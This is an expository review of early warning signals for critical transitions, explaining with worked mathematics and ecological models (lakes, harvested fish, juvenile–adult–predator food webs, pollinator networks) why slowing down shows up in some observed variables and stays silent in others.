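# Which variables carry early warning signals in systems with many parts

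## What is an early warning signal, and why does the choice of variable matter?

An early warning signal is a statistical change in measured data, usually a rise in variance or autocorrelation, that can appear as a system loses stability, before it shifts abruptly to a different state. Ecologists look for such signals in lakes and fish stocks, climate scientists in ice cores and sea-floor sediment, and neurologists in brain recordings. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed these signals in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Nature, 2009), reprinted as a chapter of Dakos's doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011). They argued that systems with little else in common behave alike near a point of collapse, so an observer might detect an approaching collapse without a good model of the mechanism.

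### Steady states and tipping points

A steady state is one that a system stays in if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A shallow, clear lake with many plants is a standard example. The plants hold down the sediment and keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. If nutrients from farmland seep in a little faster each year, the lake looks much the same for a long time. Past some level of nutrients, the plants can no longer keep the water clear enough for their own growth, and the lake turns murky. Cutting the nutrients to just below that level does not bring the plants back, because other feedbacks keep the water murky.

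The nutrient supply is the slowly changing condition, and the value at which the clear state disappears is the tipping point. The usual mathematical form is the saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, work with its simplest equation, which (with the sign of the condition turned round) reads

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system and a is the condition, which drifts down towards zero. While a is positive, the system has a stable resting state at x = √a and an unstable one, called the edge state, at x = −√a. The edge state sits on the boundary between two basins of attraction. A basin is the set of starting points from which the system runs to the same resting state. As a falls, the stable state and the edge state move towards each other. They merge at a = 0, and below zero neither exists, so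 the system must move elsewhere.

When x is a small distance u from the stable state, du/dt is approximately −2√a · u. The disturbance decays at a recovery rate k = 2√a, and the recovery time is 1/k. As a goes to zero, k does too, and the recovery time grows without limit, which is called critical slowing down.

### What slowing down does to data

One could measure k directly by poking the system and timing its return. In most natural systems nobody can do that systematically, but the weather, births and deaths, or passing trades poke it all the time. So take a variable that drifts back to its steady state at rate k while random noise of strength σ pushes it about. The noise adds σ² to the variance per unit of time, and the recovery removes variance at a rate of 2k times whatever variance there is. The two balance at

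variance = σ²/(2k)

The correlation between the variable now and the same variable a time Δt later is the fraction of a disturbance that survives that long:

autocorrelation = exp(−kΔt)

When Δt is one sampling step, this is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself one step earlier. If Δt = 1 and k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. With Δt fixed, the autocorrelation depends only on k, but the variance also depends on σ, so stronger noise raises the variance even when the system's stability has not changed.

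Most of the change comes late, because k depends on the square root of a. When the condition has covered half the distance to the tipping point, k has fallen by only 29 percent and the variance has risen by 41 percent. The tenfold rise in the example occurs when the condition has covered 99 percent of the distance.

A less abstract model behaves in much the same way. Scheffer and colleagues illustrated their review with a harvested population X that follows dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1), where c is the maximum harvest rate and the stock collapses at c ≈ 2.604. The slope at the steady state gives k ≈ 0.78 at c = 1 and k ≈ 0.55 at c = 1.8, about halfway to the collapse. At c = 2.6, just short of the collapse, k is about 0.04, and a disturbance that took a little over one time unit to fade at c = 1 takes 26. Over the same range, the stock falls from about 8.9 to 5.0. A manager might well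 notice that decline but would have no particular reason to think a collapse was close.

The formulas hold only under two requirements that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe. The noise must fluctuate much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the condition drifts, so that the data at each moment look as if the condition were constant. The second requirement fails very near the tipping point, because the recovery time grows without limit. By then, a random fluctuation may already have tipped the system.

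Laboratory experiments have established fairly well that living systems can slow down in this way. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, single out two. In one, yeast thinned to near the density at which the culture collapses recovered more slowly, and variance and autocorrelation rose. In the other, cyanobacteria under strong light recovered more slowly, and autocorrelation rose. Both experiments had controls, and the experimenters knew what kind of tipping point they were driving the culture towards.

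### The usual procedure

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only a time series. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the standard way to analyse one, using a simulation of the harvested population. They raised c steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. They then analysed the data from before the collapse as if they knew nothing else.

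They first subtracted a smoothed version of the series to remove the slow trend, since a drifting mean produces autocorrelation by itself. They then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation and the standard deviation in a window half the length of the series (485 points), moving the window one step at a time from the beginning of the series to the end. This gave a curve for each indicator. To test whether each curve rises, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of points on the curve. It is the number of pairs that go up minus the number that go down, divided by the total number of pairs, and it runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. Tau for the autocorrelation was 0.944.

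Even a stable system can produce a tau that high by chance, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data and this creates long, smooth rises. Dakos and colleagues therefore fitted a stationary model to the detrended series, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and checked how often these showed as strong a trend. The proportion was at most one in a thousand for autocorrelation and 7.3 percent for the standard deviation. The standard deviation therefore missed the customary 5 percent threshold, even though the data were evenly spaced and came from a simulation with a guaranteed tipping point.

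Early warning signals also depend on how the analyst processes and samples the data. When the analysis was repeated with other window lengths and degrees of smoothing, autocorrelation rose under every combination tried, but the standard deviation fell under some of the closest-fitting filters, probably because they had removed the fluctuations that were supposed to grow. The gap between measurements should also be shorter than the system's slowest recovery time.

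Real records are much worse than this. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, applied an early version of the procedure to eight abrupt shifts in the Earth's past, among them the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" world 34 million years ago and the drying of North Africa some 5,000 years ago. Autocorrelation rose before all eight, with taus between 0.17 and 0.83. The comparison with artificial series was less kind: about half of the trends could easily have been luck. The three that stood out came from the three most detailed records, each with more than 450 points. Taken together, the eight results had a probability of about 0.003 of arising by chance, so there is probably something there, but for any single record of modest length the method had little to offer. (Trying many indicators on one record makes chance findings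 likelier still.)

### When the signal and the collapse come apart

Everything so far assumes that a slowly changing condition is reducing the recovery rate, but many abrupt changes happen in other ways. A flood or a meteorite can push a system into another state even if its recovery rate has not fallen. Ordinary noise can do the same if it is strong enough to carry the system over the boundary of its basin, and k need not change beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no sign of slowing down and attributed the jumps to random variability in the climate, although a later study contradicted this. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, add the case of a condition that changes too fast for the system to follow. The system then falls behind its moving steady state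 and tips, even though that steady state is stable at every instant.

There are also systems in which one or both indicators fall as the threshold approaches. In a model of chaotically fluctuating prey numbers that Boettiger and colleagues reproduce, variance falls and autocorrelation rises as predation nears the level that wipes the prey out. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which the basin of attraction becomes narrower and steeper near the threshold, so the system recovers faster and both indicators decline. A test that looks only for rising trends would wrongly classify such a system as stable.

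False alarms are also possible, because slowing down also precedes changes that are gradual or harmless. The recovery rate goes to zero before a steady state gives way to a small regular oscillation, even if that oscillation grows gradually from nothing and vanishes when the condition returns to its old value. The recovery rate also goes to zero when a population shrinks smoothly to extinction, without a sudden jump, as happened to water fleas in an experiment that cut their food supply. In a case from Sonia Kéfi and colleagues (2012), a grazed population responds smoothly to heavier grazing, with no threshold. Variance and autocorrelation still climb, and only later level off and fall. During the climb, an observer may be unable to tell this from the approach to a collapse.

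Scheffer and colleagues had acknowledged both kinds of error in 2009 but were still optimistic because the signals are generic. Boettiger and colleagues argue that one has to establish that the system has a saddle-node mechanism before using slowing down as a warning. They seem to be right, judging by the Kéfi model, at least if the warning is meant to be of a collapse. A rising indicator is evidence that recovery is getting slower, but the analyst needs other information to know what happens when recovery stops.

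### More than one variable

A system with several variables has several recovery rates. Take two, x and y, both measured as distances from their steady state, and suppose that each decays by itself but also drags the other along:

dx/dt = −0.55x + 0.45y

dy/dt = 0.45x − 0.55y

The four numbers form the Jacobian, the matrix that records how a small change in each variable, near a steady state, alters the rate of change of every variable. A disturbance that raises x and y by the same amount decays at a rate of only 0.1, because each variable slows the other's return. A disturbance that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount decays at a rate of 1, because each speeds the other's return. These two patterns are the eigenvectors of the Jacobian. An eigenvector is a combination of variables that shrinks or grows without changing its proportions, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which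 it does so, here −0.1 and −1. Any other disturbance is a mixture of the two. If x alone rises by one unit, it quickly drops to about half a unit while y rises to nearly the same level, and then both decay slowly together.

The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the slowest recovery, and its eigenvector is the slow direction. When the coupling increases from 0.45 to 0.55, the dominant eigenvalue reaches zero, which is the tipping point. The other eigenvalue goes from −1 to −1.1, so recovery in that direction becomes slightly faster. Someone who recorded only the difference x − y would see the system appear to become more stable until it tipped.

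An observable is any quantity that can be computed from the state of a system and followed over time, such as a single variable, a sum or a weighted combination. Its loading is the weight it gives to the slow direction, which is zero for the observable x − y. A silent variable is one that shows no detectable warning even though the system is close to its tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues pointed to an example less artificial than x − y, a model of juvenile animals, adults and predators in which the warning appeared only in the juveniles, and only when the noise acted specifically on them. They remarked in 2013 that little was known about how to choose the right variable to watch, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen still caution that a missing signal is not evidence of safety.

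A lake, a power grid, a stock market or a large population of AI agents has hundreds of measurable quantities. Close to a saddle-node bifurcation, such a system usually has one direction in which it recovers slowly from small disturbances. The choice of variable matters because some quantities may not show this slow recovery.

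## Why does slowing down appear in some variables and not in others?

In the example with two variables, x and y both slowed down near the tipping point, but the difference x − y did not. A formula for the variance of an observable near a tipping point explains this for any number of variables. The variance depends on a few factors, and any one of them can be the reason a warning is absent.

### The variance of an observable

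Let x now stand for the whole list of variables, each as a distance from its steady state. Close to that state, the system follows

dx = Jx dt + B dW

where J is the Jacobian, dW is a set of independent random pushes, and the matrix B sets how hard each push hits each variable. The product BBᵀ (B times B with its rows and columns swapped) contains the noise variance of every variable and the covariance of the noise between every pair.

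The slow direction v is a right eigenvector of J, so Jv = λv, where λ is the dominant eigenvalue, a negative number that rises to zero at the tipping point. J also has a left eigenvector w for the same eigenvalue, with wᵀJ = λwᵀ. The entries of v show how strongly each variable takes part in the slow recovery, and the entries of w show how much a push on each variable feeds into it. The two vectors point the same way if the variables in every pair affect each other equally, as x and y did, but they generally point in different directions. The usual scaling gives v a length of 1 and sets w·v = 1, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

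To get the variance, follow the single number s = w·x. Multiplying the equation above by wᵀ gives

ds = λs dt + wᵀB dW

so s behaves like the single variable of the first section, with recovery rate |λ| and squared noise strength w·BBᵀw. Its variance is therefore (w·BBᵀw)/(2|λ|). The full state of the system is s times v plus parts that lie along the other eigenvectors, all of which recover faster. An observable that adds up the variables with weights c equals (c·v)s plus some of those faster parts, and so

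variance of c·x ≈ (c·v)² (w·BBᵀw)/(2|λ|) + remainder

Masuda (2026) proves in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* that the remainder stays bounded. The exact covariance is a sum with one term for every pair of eigenvectors, and each term's denominator is the sum of the pair's recovery rates. Only the term that pairs the slow direction with itself has a denominator that goes to zero.

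The proof assumes that a single real eigenvalue approaches zero while the others stay away from it, and that the noise does not change. It therefore doesn't cover the Hopf bifurcation, the start of an oscillation, where the real parts of two complex eigenvalues reach zero together. The choice of statistic matters there too. According to *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), the variances of both coordinates grow without limit, but their covariance tends to a constant, which is zero if the noise on the two is equally strong.

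Suppose x and y in the earlier example each receive independent noise of strength 1. With a coupling of 0.45, the slow recovery rate is 0.1 and the variance of x is 2.75, of which 2.5 comes from the first term. Raising the coupling to 0.54 lowers the rate to 0.01 and increases the variance of x to about 25, nearly all of it from the first term. The same change reduces the variance of x − y from 1 to 0.92.

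### Three ways to miss the signal

A variable shows the warning only if its loading c·v is large enough. The signal is proportional to the square of the loading, so a variable with a tenth of the loading has a hundredth of the signal.

The noise must also excite the slow direction, and this factor, w·BBᵀw, is the same for every observable. If every shock changes x and y by equal and opposite amounts, the noise never pushes the two up together. An experimenter who raised both at once would still see their slow joint recovery, but passive recording would not reveal it in x, in y or in their sum, however long it lasted. Loading and noise both mattered in the earlier model of juveniles, adults and predators.

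The last requirement is that the remainder must not mask the first term. The remainder is bounded, so the first term always exceeds it eventually, but this may happen too late to give a useful warning.

The difference between v and w is easiest to see where influence runs one way, as when an upper lake drains into a lower one. If the upper lake is losing stability, its slow fluctuations carry into the lower lake and both show the warning, but only disturbances of the upper lake excite the slow direction. If the lower lake is losing stability, disturbances of either lake help to excite its slow fluctuations, but the upper lake has a loading of exactly zero, so no record from it, however long, contains any sign of them.

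Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a system of this kind when they replace the usual noise with "red" noise, which is correlated over time. The noise drives the other variable, which has no effect on the noise. At the tipping point, the driven variable's variance goes to infinity and its autocorrelation goes to 1, while the variance of the noise stays the same. The driven variable's variance rises more steeply than under ordinary noise, but because the data are more strongly autocorrelated, an analyst needs longer windows to be sure of the rise.

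### Which of two species to watch

*How to avoid silent catastrophes by improving early warning signal detection* (Patterson, Strang and Abbott, 2019) relates the strength of the signal to three directions: the one in which the system recovers slowly, the one in which most of the noise acts, and the one that the observer records. The signal's strength grows with the square of the cosine of the angle between the slow direction and the observed one. It also grows as the main noise direction lines up with the slow direction, by an amount that depends on how much of the noise acts in the main direction.

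*When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals* (2021) gives rules for pairs of species. If the two compete or help each other, the better species to watch is generally the one whose growth slows less when its own numbers rise. If one eats the other, the better species to watch is the one that affects its partner less than its partner affects it.

A short calculation shows where both rules come from. Let species 1 and 2 limit themselves at rates p₁ and p₂, let q₁₂ be the size of the effect of species 2 on species 1, and let q₂₁ be the size of the effect the other way. At the tipping point, the loadings of the two species satisfy

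(v₂/v₁)² = (p₁/p₂) × (q₂₁/q₁₂)

Species 2 therefore has the larger loading if it limits itself less than species 1 does, or if species 1 affects it more strongly than it affects species 1. For example, if two competitors harm each other equally and have self-limitation rates of 1 and 0.25, the ratio is 4, so near the tipping point the variance of the species with the weaker self-limitation grows four times as much as the other's. Noise does not affect this ratio because both species share the same noise factor.

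Patterson, Strang and Abbott found that when the two parts of the rule conflict, self-limitation matters more under competition and mutualism, while the effects between species matter more between predator and prey. These results come from theory, and the rules appear to hold for at least some communities of more than two species. Using them requires knowing roughly how strongly the species interact, which is often hard to determine.

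### How late a masked signal comes

The formula promises that any observable with some loading will eventually show the signal. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out how long "eventually" can be. In their model a slow variable X follows the fold equation from the first section, with a condition a that falls to zero. (They write −λ for a, but λ is already the eigenvalue here.) A second variable Y fluctuates at right angles to X, always recovers at the same rate β and has nothing to do with the tipping point. The observer records a mixture,

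Z = cos(θ) X + sin(θ) Y

where θ is the angle between the recorded direction and the slow one. The recovery rate of X is 2√a, so

variance of Z = σX²/(4√a) + σY²/(2β)

Here σX and σY are the noise strengths of X and Y after multiplication by cos(θ) and sin(θ), respectively. The first term goes to infinity as a approaches zero, unless θ is exactly 90 degrees. The second term does not change, and it masks this growth.

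Set σX = 1 and β = 1, start at a = 0.5, and suppose that an analyst notices a change once the variance is 50 percent above its starting level. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use this threshold as an illustration, and a real one would depend on the amount of data. The formula then gives:

| Masking noise σY | Value of a at which the variance is up by 50% | Share of the distance to the tipping point covered | Recovery time of X by then |
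|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 56% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 99.98% | 51 |

The recovery time at the start is 0.7. The warning in the last row is useless because the stable state and the edge state are only 0.02 apart by then, and all but very weak noise would already have pushed the system over the boundary. Even if the system had not crossed, an analyst would need a window many times longer than 51 time units to measure the variance reasonably well.

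Autocorrelation does no better, because the autocorrelation of Z is an average of the autocorrelations of X and Y, weighted by their shares of the variance. As a falls from 0.5 to 0.01, 98 percent of the way to zero, the lag-1 autocorrelation of X (with one time unit between measurements) rises from 0.24 to 0.82. With σY = 10, the autocorrelation of Z rises only from 0.37 to 0.39.

A mask about ten times as strong as the signal is what one should expect from a single variable in a system of a hundred. If all the variables take an equal part in the slow direction, each has a loading of 0.1, since the squares of the loadings must add up to 1. That corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, σY is then about ten times σX. This fits the finding of Patterson and colleagues that strong signals become harder to detect as the number of species grows.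 According to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), the question of which observable carries the signal becomes pressing in high-dimensional systems.

Masking also distorts any estimate of how much time is left. An analyst who mistakes Z for X will estimate a from the variance of Z, using the fact that for X alone a is inversely proportional to the square of the variance. A 50 percent rise in variance then implies that 1/1.5², or 44 percent, of the original distance to the tipping point remains. This is correct if there is no mask, but the true figure is 21 percent with σY = 1 and 0.02 percent with σY = 10. As long as the mask is steady, the tipping point always looks further away than it is, because the mask's constant variance reduces the relative rise.

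### Masks that move

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume that X and Y receive independent noise. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, question the common practice of applying the one-dimensional theory to any measured variable. A many-variable system near a fold reduces to one dimension if there is no noise, but with noise the reduction works only for suitable observables, because noise in the other dimensions may interfere with the indicators.

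The interference can be severe if the same shocks hit both variables, because the variance of Z then contains an extra term proportional to the covariance of X and Y. This term is bounded, but it changes as one recovery rate falls, because its denominator is the sum of the two rates. Suppose that X and Y have noise of equal strength with a correlation of −0.9, that β = 1 and that θ is 70 degrees. As a falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, the variance of Z drops by 29 percent. It returns to its starting level only at a ≈ 0.011, with 98 percent of the distance covered. Until then, someone watching the variance of Z would conclude that the system had become more stable.

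In nonlinear models, too, the warning signal depends on which variable is observed. Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, simulated Stommel's model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The model reduces the ocean to two boxes, one at the equator and one near the pole, and tracks the differences in temperature (T) and salinity (S) between them. The strength of the circulation is T − S. They slowly weakened the temperature forcing until the circulation collapsed, then computed the variance of several combinations of T and S from the same run, using only data from before the collapse. The variance of T − S doubled, while that of T + S rose much further and more steadily, and that of 2T − S hardly rose at all. Circulation strength, the quantity of most interest, was therefore a mediocre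 choice for early warning.

Lohmann and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an observable may show no warning. An observable that depends on every variable should in theory show the slowing down, since the growing variance of the slow direction affects it at least slightly. In practice, other fluctuations can hide this effect, because the record is finite, the condition keeps changing, and the warning has to come before the variance diverges. Other observables depend on only some of the variables. If the slow direction involves only the variables they leave out, they will not show the slowing down, however much data is collected.

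### Positions slow down, velocities do not

A loading can also shrink as the tipping point gets closer. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show this with a system that has inertia, such as a heavy ball in a bowl that is slowly flattening out. The ball feels friction η, random pushes of strength σ, and a restoring force of α times its displacement, with α falling to zero at the tipping point. Its two variables have these variances:

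variance of position = σ²/(2ηα)

variance of velocity = σ²/(2η)

The variance of the position goes to infinity, while the variance of the velocity does not depend on α. The autocorrelation of the position goes to 1, and the autocorrelation of the velocity settles at a value that depends only on the friction and the time between measurements.

The general formula accounts for this. When the ball moves slowly back along the slow direction, its velocity is λ times its displacement, so the loading of the velocity is proportional to λ. As λ approaches zero, the square of the loading shrinks as λ² while the other factor grows as 1/|λ|, so their product goes to zero. Someone who recorded only the ball's velocity would therefore get no warning, even with accurate measurements of a variable central to the system.

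The same problem affects anyone who analyses changes instead of levels, as people who study prices usually do. In the first section's single-variable example, reducing the recovery rate from 1 to 0.1 raised the variance of the level tenfold, but the variance of the change from one time unit to the next rises only from 0.63σ² to 0.95σ² and cannot exceed σ².

Position can also be a poor observable. If friction is strong, the ball moves slowly even in a steep bowl, so the autocorrelation of its position is close to 1 from the start and can barely rise further.

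### When the variance rises and the eigenvalues stay put

The factor w·BBᵀw can also cause the opposite error, because it can grow while no eigenvalue changes. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. When the Jacobian is normal, w equals v, but when it is non-normal, w turns away from v and must become longer to keep w·v equal to 1. The same noise then excites the slow direction more strongly.

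Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, argue that this effect can imitate the whole set of early warning signals. They measure non-normality with a number κ, which is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows without limit as two of them become parallel. Their simplest model has two variables:

dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise

dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

The eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for any κ. When κ is large, n strongly affects r, but r has almost no effect on n. If α = 2 and κ = 10, raising n by one unit makes r rise to 1.9 before both decay to zero. With κ = 1, the same increase in n raises r to only 0.19.

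Under constant noise these surges add up. For α = 2, with the noise parameter of the model set to 1, the formula that Troude and colleagues derive gives a variance of r of 0.67 at κ = 1 and 8.9 at κ = 10. The eigenvalues are −1 and −3 in both cases. Meanwhile the variance of n falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.58, so here too the choice of variable matters: r gives a false alarm and n does not. (Far from a tipping point the remainder is not small. The first term of the general formula would by itself give a variance of about 25 at κ = 10, and a negative remainder brings it down to 8.9.)

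Most networks in which influence runs mainly one way are non-normal to some degree. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (2026) describes epidemic models as strongly non-normal, because the coupling between susceptible and infected people is asymmetric. The paper tests whether any disturbance can grow before it decays, which is possible if the average of J and its transpose has a positive eigenvalue. In the two-variable model with α = 2, this happens once κ exceeds 3.73, the same threshold that Troude and colleagues derive for the start of temporary instability. The threshold falls to 1 as the dominant eigenvalue goes to zero. Troude and colleagues conclude that systems pass through this temporary instability before they reach a real tipping point, so false signals appear before true ones.

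Their simulations show two ways an analyst might wrongly infer that a bifurcation is approaching. In a system of ten variables with fixed eigenvalues between −1 and −10 and κ = 30, the average of the variables had occasional large bursts. During a burst, the estimated recovery rate approached zero, and variance and autocorrelation rose. In another set of simulations, κ grew over time, and the indicators looked much like those of systems approaching a real bifurcation.

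It is hard to say how often this happens outside simulations. A constant κ makes the variance high but does not make it rise over time, so an analyst who uses long windows should see a steady rise only if the interactions are becoming more lopsided. To support their case, Troude and colleagues report clear non-normal dynamics in brain recordings from epileptic seizures. But researchers still disagree on whether a seizure is a tipping point, so the recordings cannot show how many published warnings were false.

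The imitation is also less complete than the paper suggests. The paper measures slowing down by the correlation time at very short lags, which grows without limit as κ increases. At longer lags, the eigenvalues again determine how fast correlations decay. For α = 2, raising κ from 1 to 10 increases the autocorrelation of r over one time unit from 0.29 to 0.51, and no value of κ can raise it above 0.53. Near a real tipping point, it would go to 1. With measurements every 0.1 time units, the usual one-variable formula would give r a recovery rate of 1.46 for κ = 1 and 0.23 for κ = 10, a convincing but false sign of lost stability. Between lags of two and three time units, the autocorrelation in both systems decays at a rate of about 1, the true slow rate. By then it is below 0.2, and measuring a correlation that small takes a long record.

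## Which populations in an ecosystem give warning, and which stay silent?

Most of the silent variables so far have been rather artificial, such as a difference between two quantities or a mixture with unrelated noise. In an ecosystem, the silent variable can be the population that collapses. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in the model of juvenile prey (J), adult prey (A) and predators (P) mentioned earlier. The predators eat only adults, and the three populations follow

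dJ/dt = bA − J/(1 + J²) − μ_J J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − μ_A A

dP/dt = cAP − μ_P P

Here J is the number of juveniles, not the Jacobian. Adults produce young at rate b, and predators turn eaten adults into new predators at rate c. Each μ is a death rate. Juveniles mature at rate J/(1 + J²), which falls once J exceeds 1 because of crowding. Boerlijst and colleagues set b = c = 1, μ_J = 0.05 and μ_A = 0.1, and slowly raised the predators' death rate μ_P.

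The collapse begins when juveniles are born faster than they can mature or die. Predators increase when A is above μ_P and decrease when it is below, so at a steady state A equals μ_P. A higher predator death rate therefore means more adults and more births. Juveniles mature or die at a combined rate of J/(1 + J²) + 0.05J, which peaks at 0.553 when J is about 1.12 and does not return to that level until J reaches 8.8. As μ_P rises from 0.40 to 0.553, the predators' steady level falls by only about 5 percent. Once μ_P passes 0.553, births exceed the peak rate, so juveniles build up, hardly any mature, and the predators starve. The number of juveniles rises from 1.1 to 8.8, and the number of predators falls from 0.80 to 0.10.

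### Four kinds of noise

Boerlijst and colleagues started at μ_P = 0.40 and raised it in steps of 0.001. They ran the model for 60,000 time units at each step, with small random changes to the death rates, and used the last 50,000 to compute the lag-1 autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A shortage of data can't explain a missing signal in this experiment. They applied the noise in four ways:

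| Death rates that fluctuate | Juveniles | Adults | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | Warning | None | None |
| Adults only | None | None | None |
| All three, independently | Warning | None | None |
| All three, identically | None | None | None |

The predator population never showed a warning signal, although it is the one that collapses. When noise acted on the adults, or when identical noise acted on all three populations, autocorrelation fell in all of them as the collapse approached.

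The loadings explain most of the table. At the tipping point, the loadings of juveniles, adults and predators on the slow direction are proportional to 1, 0 and −0.09. Adults therefore contribute nothing to the slow variance, and predators contribute less than one percent as much as juveniles.

The other two eigenvectors together describe a damped oscillation in the numbers of predators and prey. The Jacobian gives these recovery rates:

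| μ_P | Recovery rate in the direction that eventually fails | Rate at which the oscillation dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.553 | 0 | 0.45 |

Until μ_P reaches about 0.53, the oscillation is the slowest part of the system, and it is getting faster. Noise that excites only the oscillation therefore produces falling autocorrelation all the way to the collapse. The direction in which the system collapses is the slowest only for the last 15 percent of the range from μ_P = 0.40 to the collapse.

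### Why shocks to the adults leave no trace

Noise on the adults produces no early warning because, at the tipping point, the left eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0, −1.25). The adults' entry is zero, so a push on them contributes nothing to the slow direction.

Suppose a mild winter leaves some extra adults. They produce extra young, but they also support extra predators, which then push the number of adults below normal. The predators' growth rate is A − μ_P, so their numbers can return to normal only if the surplus of adults and the later deficit cancel out over time. The extra births and the later shortfall in births then cancel too, so the number of juveniles doesn't change in the long run.

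Identical noise on all three populations fails for a different reason. At the tipping point, a bad spell that kills 1 percent of each population removes 0.0112 juveniles directly. But it also removes predators, and while they recover, the adults are above their normal level and produce extra young, which offset 0.0100 of the loss. About a tenth of the loss remains, so the variance is about one percent of what the same noise on juveniles alone would cause.

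This cancellation is fragile. If the correlation between the shocks to juveniles and to predators is 0.9 instead of 1, the noise factor is about 17 times as large, which is roughly a fifth of its value with noise on the juveniles alone. All three populations therefore stay silent only under rather special noise. The adults and predators don't need such noise to stay silent, because their loadings don't depend on the noise.

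Boerlijst and colleagues tried several variations with noise on the adults. They found no warning when the noise was correlated over time or when they randomly changed the number of adults itself. They also found none at the model's second tipping point, at μ_P ≈ 0.435, where the system jumps back.

They also studied a much more detailed model, a three-level food chain in which the middle consumers differ in body size. The top predators collapse when their death rate reaches about 0.038. With independent noise on the death rates of all juvenile consumers, neither the juvenile nor the adult consumers gave a warning. So monitoring juveniles does not always provide a warning, even in populations with an age structure.

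Boerlijst and colleagues point out that surveys of exploited marine fish often count only the older, more mature individuals. Even in the simpler model, such a survey would miss the only population with a signal.

### The species that are about to change

In *Identifying best-indicator species for abrupt transitions in multispecies communities* (2018), Vasilis Dakos simulated communities of competing species under increasing stress to test whether a species in danger of collapse shows the strongest signal. Variance and autocorrelation rose most in the species that were about to collapse and in those that were about to invade. But according to Science Trends' *Canaries in a coal mine*, a plain account of the same study, some species changed a great deal without any trend in their indicators, because other species were driving the change. The predators in the model of Boerlijst and colleagues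 are an extreme case.

Geometry explains the link between slowing down and later change. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the stable state and the edge state approach each other along the slow direction, and the system leaves along that direction. If nothing deflects it afterwards, the new state should lie in roughly the same direction. In the juvenile–adult–predator model, it lies exactly in that direction. At the tipping point, the old and new states differ by +7.7 juveniles, no adults and −0.70 predators, which are the same proportions as in the slow direction, (1, 0, −0.09). A species with a small loading can still lose most of its population, as the predators do here. They lose seven-eighths of their number because there were few of them to begin with.

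Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2019), in *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, used this geometry to forecast which species will decline. They simulated plants and pollinators that depend on each other, and gradually changed how much each species relied on each partner until the community tipped. They estimated the slow direction as the direction of largest variance in the fluctuations before the tipping point. This gives the relative size of each species' change but not the sign, because an eigenvector can point either way along its line. They inferred the sign from the direction in which the fluctuations were skewed.

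A forecast counted as accurate if it had the right sign and matched the actual shift more closely than 99 percent of random directions would. Nearly all forecasts were accurate when species of the same kind did not compete, but only about half were at the strongest level of competition tested. Strong competition often made the community start to oscillate when it lost stability, and it then ended up in one of several states by chance.

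When the loss of a few species brought down the rest, the slow direction correctly identified the first losses but underestimated the later ones. It describes the system only near its present state, so it can't show how the survivors will cope without the species already lost. Lever and colleagues suggest using the number of species expected to decline as a rough guide. In the likely cascades, an average of 7 out of 10 species were expected to decline.

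### Specialists or generalists?

Evidence conflicts on whether ecologists can pick the right species from its place in the community. In Dakos's communities, the number of species that a species interacted with was unrelated to its indicators. Malpas (2025), in *The distribution and value of early warning signals in food webs*, simulated complex food webs and found that specialists low in the food chain had the greatest capacity for warning signals.

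In *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks*, Lv, Wang and Li (2024) recommend nearly the opposite for pollinators. They took a network of flower visits recorded in Norfolk, England, and randomly deleted 80 percent of the pollinators, leaving 17 plants and 13 pollinators. In their model of this reduced network, pollinators die out in two steps as their decay rate increases. All but one disappear at a rate of about 1.11. The survivor is *Bombus pascuorum*, a bumblebee that visits more kinds of plants than any other pollinator in the network. It disappears at about 1.18.

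Lv and colleagues found that the pollinators that survive into the intermediate state, mainly generalists, gave earlier and more accurate warnings of complete collapse. Earlier work had favoured specialists as indicators because they die out sooner. Lv and colleagues argue that specialists probably give false warnings of complete collapse, since most are gone before the intermediate state begins.

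Calling this warning "false" is harsh, because growing fluctuations in a specialist as the rate nears 1.11 correctly signal the first step, and a conservationist would presumably want to know about the loss of twelve pollinators out of thirteen. The signal is misleading only if it is read as a warning of the second step. Each tipping point has its own slow direction, so the best species to watch depends on which collapse one is worried about. That may be partly why studies of different models recommend different species.

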